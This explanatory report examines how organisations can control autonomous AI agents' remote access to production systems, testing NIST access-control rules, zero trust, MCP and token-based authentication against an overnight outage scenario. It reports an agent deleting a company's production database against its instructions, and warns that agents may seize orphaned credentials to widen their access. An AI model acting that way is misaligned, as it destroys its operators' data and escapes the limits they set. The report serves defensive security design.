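# Controlling remote network access by autonomous AI agents to production systems

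## Remote access to production systems and how AI agents use it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out successive actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Organisations now let agents connect over a network to the databases, servers and cloud accounts that run live services, where they investigate faults, run queries and restart software. Controlling that access means deciding which systems an agent can reach, what it can do there and when its access ends. Engineers built most of the tools for this before agents existed, for human administrators and for conventional software that, unlike an agent, does the same thing every time it runs.

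### Production systems

A production system serves real users or holds live data. Engineers keep it separate from test and staging copies, which they can break without harming anyone. For example, a shop's production database holds orders that customers have paid for, while its staging database might hold invented ones.

That separation is only as strong as the credentials on either side of it. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, key, certificate or token. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent was supposed to be doing routine work in a test environment but used a token that could delete live storage. The hosting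 provider, Railway, later recovered the data and now holds such deletions for 48 hours before they become final. Crane is not a neutral witness, and he partly blamed Railway. Still, the opinion piece ITWeb's *Every agent is a database user* seems right that the deletion succeeded because the token permitted it, even though the agent's instructions forbade it.

Agents can do some work on a copy of the live data. *Best practices for AI agents*, a guide from the database supplier Tiger Data, recommends pointing an exploring agent at a fork (an isolated copy that the agent can write to and the owner can discard) or at a read replica, which keeps its queries away from the primary database. Either one protects the live service from the agent's mistakes, but both contain real customer records that could leak. A copy also doesn't help when the task is to repair the live service itself.

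### Remote access and the usual routes in

Remote access is the use of a system over a network by a person or program that is not on that system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mostly uses the term more narrowly. In its glossary, *remote access* covers connections from outside, typically through an external network such as the internet, and a separate entry, *network access*, also includes local networks. The broader sense suits agents better because an agent often runs in the same cloud network as the database it queries. Several of NIST's definitions already include "a process acting on behalf of a user", so the idea of software connecting by itself is not new, though the wording implies that a user is behind the process.

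A session begins when whoever is connecting passes authentication, the check that they are who they claim to be, and lasts until the resulting access ends.

A remote shell gives the broadest access of the usual routes. Secure Shell (SSH) is a protocol that opens an encrypted command line on another machine. The administrator logs in with a password or private key, then types commands as if sitting at the server. Anyone using the shell can run whatever the logged-in account is allowed to run.

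A database connection gives narrower access. A client program contacts the database over the network, presents a user name with a password or certificate, and sends queries, usually in SQL. The database applies the login's permissions regardless of who or what is using it. ITWeb argues that the database identifies an agent only by its login, which is either the agent's own or that of the application it came through.

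Agents can also reach production systems through the cloud provider's programming interface, or API. It accepts web requests to create, change, stop or delete whole servers, disks and databases, and each request needs a credential. The PocketOS deletion took a single API call.

The newest route is a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). MCP divides the work between a host, a client and a server (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The host is the application that coordinates the model and keeps the conversation. It creates one client for each server it connects to, and each server offers named tools, such as one that runs a query. A server can be a process on the same machine or a remote service. An MCP server usually relies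 on one of the other routes. For example, a server with a tool for looking up orders still has to connect to the orders database with a credential that the database accepts.

In the previous version of MCP, a client calling a remote server first completed a handshake and received a session identifier, which it attached to every later request. The version of 28 July 2026 removed both. In an example from the release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a search that used to need a handshake first is now one self-contained request that carries its protocol version and the name of the tool, and any copy of the server can answer it. If a server has to remember something between calls, it gives the model an explicit identifier, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back. These changes don't shorten the agent's access, which still lasts from authentication until the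 credential stops working. A security team can't cut an agent off by closing its protocol session, because the protocol no longer has sessions.

The main software kits for this route are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the final announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of how many agents are at work, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Honeycomb, a customer that makes a tool engineers use to inspect running systems, gives a more telling figure in the same announcement, reporting that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

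### How a human administrator connects

An engineer working from home who needs to restart a service first logs in to the company's identity system with a password and a second factor, either a code from her phone or a touch on a hardware key. Software on her laptop then opens a virtual private network (VPN), which TechTarget describes as an encrypted connection over a less secure network such as the internet. Many companies add a bastion host or use one instead of the VPN. This is an intermediate machine stripped of unnecessary software and services, and the production servers accept logins only from it. The engineer opens an SSH session to the bastion and a second one from there to the server. She reads the logs, restarts the service, checks that it is running and logs out. If she forgets to log out, an idle timer may end the session.

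Once a VPN tunnel is up, a remote user's access depends largely on whether the network treats the connection as internal. NIST's catalogue of security controls, in the passage reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-17*, accepts that an organisation with a properly implemented encrypted VPN can treat such connections as internal. The difficulty is that internal users have traditionally had broad access. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes enterprise networks in which anyone who has authenticated can reach a broad collection of resources, and an intruder who gets past the perimeter can move from machine to machine unhindered.

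Their alternative is zero trust, a term that John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester. A zero trust system checks who is making each request, from what device, for which resource and at what time, and grants no trust based on network location. A request from inside the company network has to meet the same requirements as one from a café. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind a checkpoint to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed security is considered trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to each resource to make that area as small as possible.

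*Zero Trust Architecture* is not entirely clear about how often access should be checked. Its definition of zero trust refers to decisions per request, but one of its tenets grants access per session and allows the evaluation to have happened only "sometime recently". The difference hardly matters for an engineer who types a dozen commands in ten minutes, but it could matter a great deal for a program that can send hundreds of requests in that time. The publication also expects most enterprises to mix zero trust with the older perimeter model, so an agent may well encounter both.

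### What an agent does with a connection

A language model without tools can only suggest steps, which a person then carries out one by one. An agent does the carrying out as well, in a loop:

1. The program around the model sends it the task, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output names a tool and the arguments for it, for instance a database query.
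2. The program reads this output as a tool call and prepares it, attaching a credential where the tool needs one.
3. A network request goes out to the database, server, cloud API or MCP server.
4. The result comes back, the program adds it to the model's input, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model's output contains no further tool call or when the program reaches a limit.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, also note that the agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times before it returns a response. The model itself only produces text, so anything it does to a production system has to go through the second and third steps, where an organisation can put a control.

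Conventional software already logs in to networks unattended. A nightly backup job, for example, uses a service account, which is a non-human account for software whose behaviour is fixed in its code. An administrator can read that code and list the calls it will make. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes agents from such software because they assemble their sequence of calls while running, from text that mixes their instructions with the results of earlier calls. Two routes to the same goal may use different resources, and permission for one may not cover the other. The agent's plan is often incomplete when somebody has to decide what it may do.

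NIST's 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that an agent with broad access may try several paths to its goal, use tools or data that nobody expected, and delete an entire dataset in the process. It adds that an agent's speed and scale can far surpass a person's. The warning is the judgment of identity specialists at NIST, not a measurement, though the nine-second incident at PocketOS is consistent with it.

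### Whose access the agent uses

Many agents run on an employee's own computer under that employee's account. This is a quick and convenient way to start, but the NIST staff warn that it undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who took an action. The agent can do whatever the employee can do, and the systems it connects to may have no way to tell the two apart.

They favour giving the agent its own identity, with its own credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Somebody then has to register the agent and decide what it needs, which is work that using a borrowed account avoided. Some products combine the two approaches. In Teleport's *Beams Database Demo*, an agent runs in a small isolated virtual machine and receives a new identity, but it has the permissions of the user who created the machine, within limits that administrators set.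 According to the same documentation, a person logging in gets a multi-factor prompt by default, while an agent reads its credentials from a file and needs no separate login step.

An outside supplier may also run the agent. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), made its DevOps Agent generally available in March 2026. The agent investigates incidents in customers' systems on AWS, on other clouds and in their own data centres. The customer decides what access to grant, but the program and the model belong to the supplier, and the customer has far less say in how they work. Zero trust planning has long allowed for something similar, since Rose and colleagues assume that contracted services will bring devices onto the network that the enterprise neither owns nor configures. There is less guidance for agents. The project that Booth and colleagues propose concentrates on enterprise uses, where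 an organisation can see and control more, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. An agent run by a contracted supplier falls somewhere between these two cases. The project was still soliciting comments in November 2026, according to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (where "SI", for super intelligence, has replaced "AI").

### An alert at 03:00

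For example, an online shop's monitoring system might raise an alert at 03:00, while the engineers are asleep, because payments are going through but order confirmations have stopped. The alert starts an operations agent, which runs in the shop's cloud account under its own identity. The agent has to read from the production orders database to find out where the orders are stuck, and restart the service that sends confirmations.

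Products already work much like this. AWS advertises that its agent starts investigating the moment an alert comes in, "whether at 2 AM or during peak hours". AWS contrasts this with an older routine, in which an on-call engineer wakes up, reads the ticket, gives a coding tool access to the logs and asks it to investigate. There, the engineer opens the session and the tool works inside it, whereas the agent at the shop opens the session itself.

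When the night goes well, the loop runs three times. In the first pass, the model outputs a query that counts recent orders by status, and the result shows them piling up just before confirmation. In the second, it outputs a restart command for the cloud API. In the third, it repeats the query, the result shows the backlog shrinking, and the agent writes a short report for the morning.

But if the restart does not help, the agent might try another restart, inspect a neighbouring service, or edit the order records to push them through manually. Each is a sensible way to try to get confirmations moving, and nothing in the loop marks where the agent's job stops. The orders database also holds names and addresses, so even a read-only query can return more data than the task needs.

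The shop can put six kinds of control around the agent:

- Authentication establishes that the program asking for access really is the operations agent, at an hour when nobody is there to answer a prompt on a phone.
- An access policy, meaning the rules that say which identity may perform which operation on which resource, lets the agent read the orders and restart the one service and refuses the rest.
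- A gateway, an intermediate system between the agent and production, checks each request and passes on only those that the policy allows.
- Network restrictions block the direct routes by which the agent's traffic could reach the database or the internet without going through the gateway.
- Session termination cuts off the agent's access once confirmations are flowing again, or sooner if someone decides to withdraw it.
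- Human approval and monitoring give an engineer the chance to refuse the restart beforehand, or to see what the agent is doing in time to stop it.

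## What remote access rules assume about the person connecting

Engineers writing remote access rules for an AI agent can start with NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the catalogue on which US federal agencies build their security programmes. It already covers remote access, sessions, logins and maintenance. But several of its rules depend on something a person eventually does and an agent may never do, such as stopping for lunch, logging out or answering a phone.

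### How the catalogue treats people and programs

Each entry in SP 800-53 has a short requirement, usually with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion that explains its purpose. AC-12, for example, requires an organisation to end user sessions automatically under conditions it chooses. An organisation could comply by ending agents' sessions after ten minutes and employees' sessions after eight hours. Optional additions, called enhancements, have a number in brackets, so AC-17(9) is the ninth enhancement to AC-17, the remote access control.

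The catalogue refers to processes acting for a user, so an agent is not exempt just because it isn't a person. NIST limits AC-8, which requires warning banners before login, to interfaces with human users. The entries on device locks, session termination and re-authentication have no such limit, although they depend on human habits far more than a banner does.

The catalogue also limits its definition of remote access to connections through external networks, so AC-17 and its enhancements may not apply to the shop's agent, which connects from inside the same cloud account. MA-4, on nonlocal maintenance, does cover internal networks, and restarting a stuck service is ordinarily considered maintenance. However, its discussion describes work done by "individuals", so it is an awkward fit for the agent too. An organisation that wants AC-17's protections to cover agents inside its own network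 would do best to state this in its policy.

### The rules one by one

NIST mostly doesn't state what its rules assume about the operator. The assumptions below follow from each control's requirements and the reasons given in its discussion.

| Control | What it requires | Premise about the operator | Does it hold for an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-17, remote access | Authorise each type of remote access in advance and document its limits | The ways of connecting are few and known beforehand | Yes, if the organisation treats agent access as a type of its own |
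| AC-17(1), monitoring and control | Monitor and control remote access with automated tools | Misuse lasts long enough for someone to act on a finding | Partly. Logs capture what an agent does, but the damage may be complete before anyone reads them |
| AC-17(3), managed access points | Route remote access through authorised, managed points | The operator has no other way in | Yes, if the network blocks the other routes |
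| AC-17(4), privileged commands | Allow them remotely only for defined needs, with evidence that someone can assess | Someone can state the needs before the session | Partly. The model may choose a command that nobody expected |
| AC-17(9), disconnection | Be able to cut off remote access within a set time | The operator can do little damage in that time | Only if the time is very short |
| AC-10, concurrent sessions | Cap the number of simultaneous sessions per account | One person uses one account | Partly. Copies of an agent with separate accounts each get their own allowance |
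| AC-11, device lock | Lock the device after inactivity or when the user leaves it | The operator sits at a device and sometimes walks away | No |
| AC-12, session termination | End the session on conditions such as inactivity, an incident or a time of day | The operator falls silent when the work is over | No. But incident triggers and fixed hours work without this premise |
| SC-10, network disconnect | End the network connection behind a communications session | Losing the connection interrupts the operator | Barely. An agent can reconnect in moments while its credential works |
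| IA-2, user authentication | Identify each user, link that identity to processes acting for the user, and (in its enhancements) require several factors | A person is behind each process and can supply a second factor | Not when the agent opens the session itself |
| IA-11, re-authentication | Authenticate users again in defined situations, such as before privileged actions | A successful answer shows that the same person is still there | No. The agent can answer from a stored credential |
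| MA-4, nonlocal maintenance | Approve, monitor and record maintenance over a network, and close the session when it is complete | An individual does the work and knows when it is finished | Partly. Approval and records still work, but the model's output determines when the agent stops |

Under AC-12, all of a session's processes end when the session does, except those the user created specifically to continue afterwards. For agents, this exception could matter more than the rule itself. It makes sense for a long file transfer or an overnight calculation, but it also covers an agent that an engineer starts in the evening and leaves working until morning. If her session ends on time, the organisation has complied with AC-12 even though the agent is still working in production.

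NIST acknowledges that AC-10, its control limiting concurrent sessions, does not address one user with sessions on several accounts. Few employees have more than two or three accounts, but agents may routinely run under separate identities. In Teleport's product, for example, each isolated machine receives a new identity. Ten copies of an agent could then hold ten sessions even if the cap were one session per account.

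Rules for privileged commands are hard to apply to agents partly because of how the term is defined. Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.15* reproduces a passage from SP 800-171, a related NIST publication for contractors that handle sensitive government information. The passage describes a privileged command as "human-initiated", whether the person types it or a process issues it on the person's behalf. A restart that an engineer asks her agent to perform clearly qualifies. At the shop, though, a monitoring alert started the agent and the model's output specified the restart, so the nearest human act may be configuring the alert weeks earlier. An auditor could reasonably count that as human initiation. If the auditor doesn't, some of the most powerful commands an agent issues fall outside the definition.

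The disconnection rule, AC-17(9), seems the most useful for agents, but ordinary organisations may not have adopted it. NIST's baselines are sets of controls it recommends as a starting point for systems at a given level of risk. CSF Tools' *AC-17*, an online reference to the catalogue, lists AC-17(9) only under the baselines for operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment, whereas the enhancement on privileged commands is in the general moderate and high baselines. A company can therefore meet the general baseline without deciding how quickly it must be able to cut off a remote operator.

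### Persistence

An agent is persistent when nothing about its work makes it stop. It has no working day and no reason to log out. People do stop, and the device lock is for when they leave their desks but don't want to end the session. NIST adds that locking a device does not replace logging out where an organisation requires users to log out at the end of the workday.

An engineer might start an agent under her own account, then go to lunch. Her laptop locks after five minutes, which prevents a passer-by from using the keyboard. The screen lock doesn't stop programs that are already running, so the agent keeps querying the database.

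An inactivity timer does no better, because whether an agent is inactive has little to do with whether its work is over. If the agent checks the orders table every thirty seconds to see whether a backlog has returned, a fifteen-minute timer never runs out, even if nobody needs the answer any more. A ten-second timer would run out while the model was still producing its next step, and the agent could simply log in again. No timer value for the blank in AC-12 solves this. A fixed limit on session length does, as long as the agent can't renew its access without a new decision.

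An agent that finishes each task in four minutes still counts as persistent here if its access stays open for the next alert. The work can also outlast the agent that began it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second agent, to which the first has delegated part of a task, may continue after the first has changed its plan, and that a message may still be waiting in a queue when someone withdraws the approval for it. Ending the first agent's session does not stop the second agent or remove the message from the queue.

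### Speed

An agent can complete many operations before a person could notice the first one and react. Under AC-17(9), the organisation sets the disconnection time, which should depend on how critical the system is and how urgently access has to end. Five minutes might be quick for disconnecting a suspicious employee, but an agent making two requests a second could make 600 more in that time. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds and a single call, so almost any disconnection time that relies on a person would have been too long.

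An agent's speed also causes problems for rules that define suspicious behaviour by what people normally do. Under IA-10, on adaptive authentication, an organisation can demand further proof of identity when someone accesses more information than individuals routinely would. An agent working as intended might exceed that threshold all day. If it shares an employee's account, raising the threshold to accommodate it also makes it harder to spot someone who has stolen the account. Giving the agent its own identity lets the organisation set a different threshold for it.

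The catalogue does address fast software in AC-23, its control on data mining. NIST suggests limiting the number and frequency of database queries and notifying staff of unusual ones. A rate limit works as well on an agent as on a script because it doesn't depend on who sends the queries. However, it also slows the agent during an outage, when speed is the main reason for using one, and it doesn't prevent a single destructive call.

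### Starting without a person

A session is self-initiated when no person is present as it opens. This matters for out-of-band authentication, a form of login check under IA-2 in which the server contacts the user through a second channel, such as her phone, to confirm that she made the request. At the shop, the phone belongs to an engineer who is asleep and has requested nothing. If she taps "approve" without looking, the check confirms nothing, and if she doesn't wake up, the order confirmations stay stuck.

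Multi-factor login requires at least two different kinds of proof: something the user knows, something she has or something she is. For a program, a password and a private key may both be data in the same storage, so an intruder who copies one can probably copy the other. An enhancement to IA-2 prevents this for people by requiring that one factor come from a separate device, but an unattended agent has nobody to use the device. The replacements for multi-factor login rely on evidence about the program and where it is running.

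Maintenance rules are written for work that people know about beforehand. Under an enhancement to MA-4, designated staff approve each session, and others receive the date and time of planned maintenance. The approver needs to know enough about security and the system to judge whether the work is appropriate. When a fault occurs at 03:00, nobody has planned the work. The shop could approve a category of session in advance, such as "investigate stuck confirmations and restart the service", but the approver would be judging a description of the work before anyone knows what the fault is.

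Re-authentication doesn't ensure that a person is involved, because an agent that keeps its credential in a file can pass the second check as easily as the first. Passing shows only that the program still has a working credential, not that anyone still wants the task done. The check does give the organisation a regular opportunity to refuse access, but someone must already have decided to refuse it.

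These properties can occur separately. An agent that starts itself once a week and sends three slow queries is self-initiated but not fast. If an engineer starts an agent by hand and forgets about it, the agent is persistent without being self-initiated. A remedy for one property may do nothing for the others, so each is worth considering separately. For example, requiring a person to approve every session does not limit how long the session lasts or how much the agent does in it.

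### Whether agents break the rules

The case that agents break these rules has four steps:

1. A rule that depends on a trigger limits the operator only if the trigger occurs.
2. For idle timers, device locks, second-factor prompts and scheduled maintenance, the trigger or the response comes from ordinary human behaviour. People pause, leave the room, carry phones and plan their work.
3. An agent doesn't behave in these ways, or does so without revealing whether its access should continue.
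4. An organisation can therefore comply with all its remote access rules and still not limit an agent.

The first three steps seem right to me as a matter of logic, but the fourth claims too much.

Full compliance also includes managed access points, caps on sessions, termination after an incident and defined needs for privileged commands. These controls don't depend on the operator getting tired or going home. Rules that rely on such habits fail when the operator is an agent, and an organisation that has relied on them will have to make more decisions of its own.

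*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that traditional access control authenticates an operator once and then authorises every action from predefined permissions, without considering its context. This overstates the limits of SP 800-53, which provides for re-authentication and, in AC-3(13), for permissions that depend on attributes such as the time of day, the location or the classification of a document. The criticism probably does apply to many organisations that implement only the minimum.

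Their other point, which is harder to answer, is that security architectures rely on predictable behaviour and treat a departure from it as a possible violation, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on context and is difficult to anticipate. Even an agent that worked office hours at human speed could be authorised to open a customer's record and still retrieve more than the task needs, or pass the contents to an unsuitable tool.

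### The objection from service accounts

The best reason to doubt that agents change much is that service accounts have been persistent, fast and unattended for decades. A nightly backup job logs in at 02:00 and copies millions of rows faster than anyone could follow. It has no screen to lock or phone to answer. SP 800-53 has a separate control for such software, IA-9, under which an organisation identifies and authenticates services and applications, including those that query a database, before they communicate. On this view, an agent belongs under IA-9, and its poor fit with the device lock rule is no more of a problem than the backup job's.

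The objection holds for the three properties, because none of them distinguishes an agent from a backup job. Much of what organisations have learned about service accounts also applies to agents, including the use of separate identities and narrow permissions.

After login, conventional software follows fixed code and, as Zhou and Zhang add, keeps its control logic separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent chooses its calls as it runs. This weakens the assurance that IA-9 gives. One method IA-9 suggests is code signing, which shows that a program comes from a known source and that nobody has altered it. An operator who knows this about a backup job can largely predict what it will do. With an agent, the signature may cover only the program around the model, and the same signed program could restart a service one day and edit order records the next.

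Unneeded permissions are more dangerous when an agent holds them than when a scripted job does. If a backup script's account can delete the database but the script contains no delete command, the permission will probably go unused unless an attacker takes over the account. An agent with the same permission might use it because deletion looks like a step towards its goal. Agents are also harder to monitor. An extra call from a job that makes the same forty calls every night is a clear warning, but an agent's calls vary with the fault it is investigating, so an unfamiliar call is much weaker evidence of a problem.

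The contrast between conventional software and AI agents is not absolute. Conventional software has bugs, and an SQL injection attack can make it treat hostile data as instructions too. Security engineers have long advised giving service accounts only the permissions they need because fixed code is not a complete safeguard. An organisation can also restrict an agent until it differs little from conventional software. If the shop's agent has only two tools, one that counts orders by status and one that restarts the confirmation service, an administrator can list everything it can do, though not in what order or how many times it will do it. An administrator could not make such a list for an agent with a remote shell.

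So the objection holds almost entirely for an agent with a few fixed tools, but hardly at all for one with a shell or unrestricted SQL. It also assumes that the organisation has given the agent its own account, because an agent that uses an employee's account falls under the rules for people.

### NIST's planned overlays for agents

NIST intends to adapt SP 800-53 to AI through overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance that results from tailoring a baseline. The August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers.

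NIST had not published an agent overlay by 20 October 2026, when it last updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The page still lists both agent use cases as proposed, and the only overlay text available for download is an outline for predictive AI from January. The update changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, following an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The update did not change previously issued documents.

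NIST (2026) also put the agent overlay last in its January outline, which planned a general volume followed by four overlays. That final overlay, NISTIR 8605D, would cover both single-agent and multi-agent systems. Drafts of the general volume and the predictive AI overlay were due by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. NIST expected to release further drafts through 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

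The proposed format would let NIST fix many of the rules in the table. For each control, an overlay can recommend values for the blanks, change the wording, rewrite the discussion and suggest related controls. NIST also invited proposals for controls that SP 800-53 lacks. For example, an agent overlay could set a maximum session length and exclude agents from AC-12's exception for processes that continue after logout.

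The outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, though NIST says it will revisit this assumption. According to CSF Tools' listing, that baseline doesn't include the ability to disconnect a remote operator within a set time, so the agent overlay would have to add it. The outline's lists of controls, which NIST describes as incomplete, include least privilege but none of the controls in the table. That is weak evidence about what the agent overlay will contain, because the outline covers models that do things like predict equipment failures or screen job applicants, which have little need to log in to a server and restart anything.

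## Authenticating an agent that starts its own sessions

When an engineer logs in from home with a password and a hardware key, the login identifies her, and her company can also reasonably infer that she is at the keyboard, that she is acting for herself and that she wants the session. An agent started by an alert at 03:00 can log in too, but its login doesn't support any of those inferences. The company has to establish each of them some other way, or accept that it can't.

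### What two factors prove about a person

A second factor helps because it fails for different reasons from the first. Someone who tricks an engineer into typing her password on a fake page still doesn't have the security key on her desk, and a thief who takes the key probably doesn't know the password.

The key also shows that she took part, since somebody has to touch it during login. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, call this authentication intent. Requiring her to respond to each login request makes it harder for malicious software on her laptop to log in without her noticing.

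Both benefits disappear when an agent holds the factors. A common second factor is a six-digit code, which a phone app computes from a stored secret and the current time. Any program with a copy of the secret can compute the same code. An agent that stores the secret beside the password loses the first benefit, and it loses the second because it can produce a code whenever it needs one. A successful login then proves that the caller has two pieces of data, which is barely stronger evidence than having one.

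If the agent's key is kept in a security chip, an intruder can't copy it and use it from another computer, because the chip signs with the key but never releases it. But the chip will sign whatever the agent submits, even when an intruder controls the agent. The login is therefore no evidence that a person wanted the request, though it is good evidence of which machine sent it.

For the engineer, one login answered four questions that come apart for an agent:

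- Which program is this?
- Where is it running?
- For whom does it act?
- Did anyone ask for this session?

AWS's security guidance for agents treats those started by a schedule, event, alarm or another agent as a separate case because no user is involved. It accepts several authentication methods for them, including mutual TLS, signed OAuth tokens and workload identity. Each method addresses different questions from the list, so they are not really alternatives.

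### Shared passwords and keys in files

Many organisations use none of these. According to NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity, people commonly give an agent their own personal or company credentials. The receiving system then has a plausible but wrong answer to the first question on the list, because the login identifies a person when a program is connecting.

The other shortcut is a static API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request. It is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, but anyone who has the string can use it, so it doesn't identify the program or the person behind it. According to the post, people also often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. An agent may read all of these in the course of its work, and NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent might find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more,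 and use them to gain further access. However well an organisation sets up its agent's identity, the agent could therefore still act under another one.

The problem is worse when the agent runs on an employee's computer under her account. This arrangement blurs who did what, makes it hard to keep a central register of agents, and encourages people to store static keys in local files. The post predicts that local agents will persist anyway and recommends confining them, for example in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and programs an agent can access.

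The post draws on public comments and conversations with companies, and gives no figures for how common any of this is. In a comment on the post, a reader from the security company Atsign argued that guidance won't change these habits because each was "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon". Atsign sells an alternative, but the point seems right. Teams will keep copying keys until getting a proper identity for an agent takes less effort.

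### Workload identity with SPIFFE

Workload identity replaces the stored secret with a check on the running program. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on each machine, and it issues an identity in five steps:

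1. An administrator registers the agent in advance, giving it a name and listing the properties it must have, such as a particular container image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run).
2. The helper proves to the central server which machine it is on. In a cloud, it can present a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. When the agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity over a local connection, without a password. The helper gets details of the calling process from the operating system and compares them with the registration. This check is called attestation.
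4. If they match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate with its name on it. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before it expires.
5. The agent connects to the other system with mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind most web traffic, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS both sides do, and each proves that it holds the matching private key.

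This answers the first two questions, which program is calling and where it is running. It also avoids the problem that a program needs a secret to open a vault. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may run for only a few minutes, which makes the short-lived certificate particularly suitable.

The reliability of the name on the certificate depends on how the administrator registered the agent. If the registration lists only an operating-system account, every program running under that account can obtain the agent's identity. This may not matter on a dedicated server, but on a laptop where a developer's browser, scripts and agent all share one account, the certificate is little evidence that the agent is the program connecting.

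Like code signing, even a careful registration covers only the program around the model. The certificate does not change when a supplier updates the model or when someone rewrites the agent's instructions, unless the instructions are part of the registered image.

### Token exchange: recording the user and the agent

SPIFFE does not identify the person an agent is working for, but OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access with tokens, can. A central service called the authorization server issues tokens that other systems accept. An extension called token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another that is better suited to its next request.

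Suppose an engineer asks the shop's agent, during the day, to look up an order:

1. The engineer logs in, and the application receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent sends this token to the authorization server together with one that represents itself, and names the system it wants to reach.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this engineer.
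4. It issues a new token with the engineer in the subject field and the agent in the actor field. The orders system can apply its rules to both and write both into its log.

The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the engineer and the orders system can't detect that an agent sent the request. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) want delegation to replace impersonation, so that an agent can prove what a user has delegated to it and still be distinguished from that user. In practice, Atsign comments, the log should show that Alice's agent acted on her authority, but today it often shows that Alice herself acted.

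Delegation gets harder to follow as agents pass work to other agents. A token can list the whole chain, but under RFC 8693 a receiving system should base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as informational only. A token can therefore pass the check even if an untrustworthy agent started the chain, as long as a trustworthy one finished it. Infosys also notes that an agent may act for several people within a single task, but each token has only one subject. The agent must hold several tokens and pick the right one for each request. Picking the wrong one would let it use one person's access to do another person's work.

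The larger difficulty for an agent that starts its own sessions is that token exchange requires an existing token, and at 03:00 no engineer has logged in to supply one. The shop could store a token from the previous afternoon, but the log would then attribute the restart to an engineer who was asleep. The record is more honest if the agent obtains a token in its own name, which OAuth also supports, and the shop keeps a separate register of the team responsible for it. The agent then acts on behalf of a team, and someone has to keep the register up to date.

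### Tokens that work only for their holder

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If one appears in a log, anyone who can read the log can use it until it expires. Two extensions prevent this by tying the token to a private key.

With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent creates a key pair and uses the private key to sign a short message when it requests a token. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The agent then attaches a newly signed message to every request, containing the HTTP method, the URL, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving system verifies the signature and checks that the signing key matches the key fingerprint in the token, so someone who steals only the token can't produce a valid request.

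The other extension uses mutual TLS: the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the agent's certificate into the token, and the receiving system accepts the token only over a connection that the caller opened with that certificate. This works well with SPIFFE because the agent already has a certificate. But SPIRE keeps replacing the certificate, and a token with the old fingerprint stops working, so the agent has to fetch a new token each time. DPoP is easier to use where an intermediate system ends the TLS connection, because its proof is part of the request.

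NIST recommends this kind of protection for both people and programs, and says DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on 15 September 2026, less than three weeks after the post referred readers to a draft.

Neither extension helps if an intruder also steals the private key, or takes control of the agent and uses the key from there. DPoP's signature also doesn't cover the request body. If a database tool receives all its queries at one address, a valid proof doesn't show whether a query counts records or deletes them.

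### How MCP authorises a client

The Model Context Protocol builds its authorization rules on OAuth, which Booth and colleagues describe as its primary method of authorising agents. The basic procedure for a remote server dates from MCP's 2025 revisions:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to a description of which authorization server it accepts.
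2. The client identifies itself to that authorization server and opens a browser, where the user logs in and agrees to the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token meant for this one MCP server.
4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that it is the intended recipient.

The July 2026 version of MCP removed protocol sessions, so the server can't rely on an earlier handshake and the token on each request matters more. This is normally a bearer token, so any protection from DPoP is additional to the basic procedure.

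MCP forbids a server from passing the client's token to another service, which keeps the token out of systems its issuer didn't intend it for. The shop's MCP server therefore needs a different credential to connect to the orders database. Unless it gets that credential through token exchange, the database log shows only the MCP server, and an investigator has to match two sets of logs to find the agent.

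When the agent runs at 03:00, nobody is there to log in through the browser in step 2. An optional MCP extension from November 2025 lets a client obtain a token with its own credentials, which allows unattended use but removes the step where a person approves it. Authorization itself is optional in MCP, and a server running on the same machine usually takes its credentials from the local environment, which reintroduces the static keys that NIST warns about.

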